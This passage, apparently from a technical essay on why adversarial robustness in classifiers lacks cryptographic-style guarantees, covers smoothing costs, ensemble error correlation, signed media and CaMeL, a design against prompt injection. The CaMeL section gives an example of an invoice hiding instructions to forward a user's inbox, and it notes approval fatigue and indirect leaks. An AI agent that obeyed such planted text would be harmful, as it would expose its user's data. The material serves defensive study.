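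A longer key is harder to guess, but the extra length doesn't help if the attacker can fool the classifier without the key. In the experiment with keyed monitors, attackers could do this in more than a third of cases.

Other settings have similar problems. With 100,000 noisy copies that all get the same label, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. Doubling that radius at the same noise level would take about 500 trillion copies, so the defender's computation grows much faster than the radius. The defender could raise σ instead, but the ImageNet classifier with σ = 1 has an ordinary accuracy of 44%, against 67% with σ = 0.25. More parameters help, and Hu and colleagues see no sign that the gains are levelling off, but the gain of up to 8 points came with networks at least 30 times as large.

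Under Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem, robust error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of training examples, so reducing it from 5% to 2⁻⁶⁴ would take nearly 10¹⁸ times as many examples.

The signature wrapper is the clearest exception to this premise, because a longer signing key makes forgery much harder with little extra computation. But the wrapper works by refusing altered pictures, so it provides no setting that makes recognition itself more robust. Nobody has proved that such a setting can't exist. The evidence against one is that defenders have tried many settings and attacks still take little computation. Computing a gradient takes only a few times as much computation as running the network, so an attack with 100 gradient steps, a standard test that Reznik and colleagues used, takes about as much as a few hundred runs, however large the network is.

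Progress on CIFAR-10 shows that making attacks succeed less often is different from making them harder to carry out. The best-known early method of training on adversarial examples, from 2018, has 44.04% accuracy under attack on RobustBench, and the current leader has 73.71%. But attacks using standard software still raise the leader's error rate by 20 percentage points.

### No hard problem stands behind the attack

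No known reduction turns an attack on a network trained on natural data into a solution to a standard hard problem. Such a reduction would be surprising for ordinary networks, because adversarial examples for them are easy to find. On RobustBench, a normally trained network's accuracy falls from 94.78% to zero under attack.

When an attack on a more robust network fails on a picture, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have missed one. A missed example may be easy to find with another method, or hard for every efficient attacker to find. Only the last case would be computational robustness, and we can't tell from a failed attack which case holds.

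RobustBench lists defences whose accuracy fell when attackers tried other methods. One network, built on top of an earlier network, kept 71.28% accuracy under the standard attacks but only 64.20% against adversarial examples computed on the earlier network. Another defence's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when attackers used more restarts and a method that needs no gradient.

Exact verification would show whether an adversarial example exists. Steinhardt reports that in 2017 one such method took between a second and four hours per check on networks with 300 nodes. Cohen and colleagues report that by 2019 exact methods could handle networks with up to about 100,000 internal values, but only if the designer trained them in a way that limited what they could learn. Even then, verification can show that an adversarial example exists without showing how hard it is for others to find.

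Garg and colleagues proved part of this premise by showing that any gap between efficient and unlimited attackers with white-box access requires a problem that is hard on average. A reduction is the only known way to base robustness on an established problem of this kind.

The white-box backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues connects a trained network to lattice problems for any training data, so a similar construction might help a defender. But the theorem shows only that the planted backdoor is hard to detect. An attacker can ignore it and look for the ordinary adversarial examples that the network would have had anyway. A new design would have to make every adversarial example hard to find, including those that arise from imperfect learning.

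### Errors stay at a few per cent

Even the leading network on RobustBench mislabels 6.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Cryptographers often strengthen something similarly weak by requiring many solutions at once, as in the construction of hard Boolean formulas. Andrew Yao introduced the basic technique in 1982. For example, if every efficient solver fails on at least 10% of random puzzles, one that treats 500 independent puzzles separately solves them all with probability at most 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³.

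This works because the challenger draws the puzzles independently and the solver has to solve all of them. Someone attacking a classifier needs only one picture that fools it, and every member of an ensemble receives that same picture.

The reliability of a majority vote depends heavily on whether the networks err independently. If 101 networks each erred independently on 5% of pictures, the majority would be wrong with probability of about 2⁻¹²⁷, which is small enough by cryptographic standards. But suppose that 2% of pictures are so ambiguous or so badly labelled that all 101 networks get them wrong. The majority then errs at least 2% of the time, and adding more networks doesn't help. An attacker makes this worse by searching for changes that fool many networks at once. Such changes are common, since changes designed to fool one network often fool others too.

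The definition of computational robustness weakens this premise considerably, because it uses the ordinary error as its baseline. An ordinary error of 5% does not by itself rule out a proof, as the signature wrapper shows. It is a problem because errors on ordinary inputs give attackers targets, and because nobody knows how to reduce the attacker's advantage by combining classifiers with natural inputs.

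Some tasks allow amplification. Self-correction works for addition because the user can replace one sum with several random ones. Self-correction for photographs would require a way to turn one picture into several random-looking pictures whose labels determine the original's label, and nobody has found one.

A system could also ask for fresh evidence, such as a face-recognition lock that asks a person to make ten randomly chosen expressions. If every efficient attacker failed on a substantial fraction of random expressions, Yao-style amplification might apply. A single mask that works for all expressions would defeat this approach, so the designer would need evidence that no such mask exists. Yao's technique is a theorem, but the error rates and the correlations between networks are empirical observations that may not hold for designs that supply independent instances.

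### Signing the source and limiting the damage

Developers who need a firm guarantee today usually get it from a simpler component outside the classifier. One option is to sign data at its source. Szyller lists C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed records to media files. A camera or editing program signs a statement of a file's origin and history, together with a short fingerprint of the file.

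A valid signature guarantees that someone with a particular key signed this exact file and record, and that nobody without the key has altered either since. This holds only if the signature scheme and the fingerprint function are secure and the key stays secret. An editing program can compress a picture and sign the new version, so harmless processing needn't leave the picture without a valid signature, as it does in the signature wrapper. But the user must then trust that program as well as the camera.

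The signature doesn't guarantee that the picture shows a real scene or that a classifier will label it correctly. Someone can get a valid signature on an adversarial picture by displaying it on a screen and photographing it with a signing camera. An attacker can also remove the record from a file, which defeats the protection if the classifier accepts unsigned pictures. A classifier that rejects unsigned pictures must reject many legitimate ones too. Szyller says of protected hardware, which can prove that a certain program ran unaltered, "garbage in, attested garbage out", and the same applies to signed pictures.

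Another option is to assume that an attacker will fool the model and to limit what can happen next. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that does this for agents that use tools, such as an agent asked to find an invoice in a user's inbox and send a summary to her accountant.

1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the invoice, summarise it, look up the accountant's address, send the email.
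2. A second language model reads the invoice and writes the summary. It can't use any tools.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the steps. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks a written security policy before every use of a tool.

If the invoice contains hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, they may influence the second model's output, but that model can't send anything. The first model never receives the instructions. The attacker can't add a step to the program, and the interpreter blocks any step that breaks the policy.

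The guarantee is that untrusted text can't make the agent take an action the policy forbids, however cleverly the attacker writes it. This holds without a hardness assumption or a limit on the attacker's computing time, but it depends on a correct interpreter, an honest user request and a policy that covers the actions that matter. Writing such a policy is again a specification problem, but a rule such as "send invoices only to the accountant" is much easier to state than "give a correct answer".

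CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the summary is true. The invoice can still cause the second model to report the wrong amount, and the accountant will receive it. If the policy asks the user to approve doubtful steps, she may grow tired of the questions and approve a harmful one. Information can also leak indirectly. For example, if the program repeats a visible action once for each item in a private list, an observer can learn the list's length by counting the repetitions.
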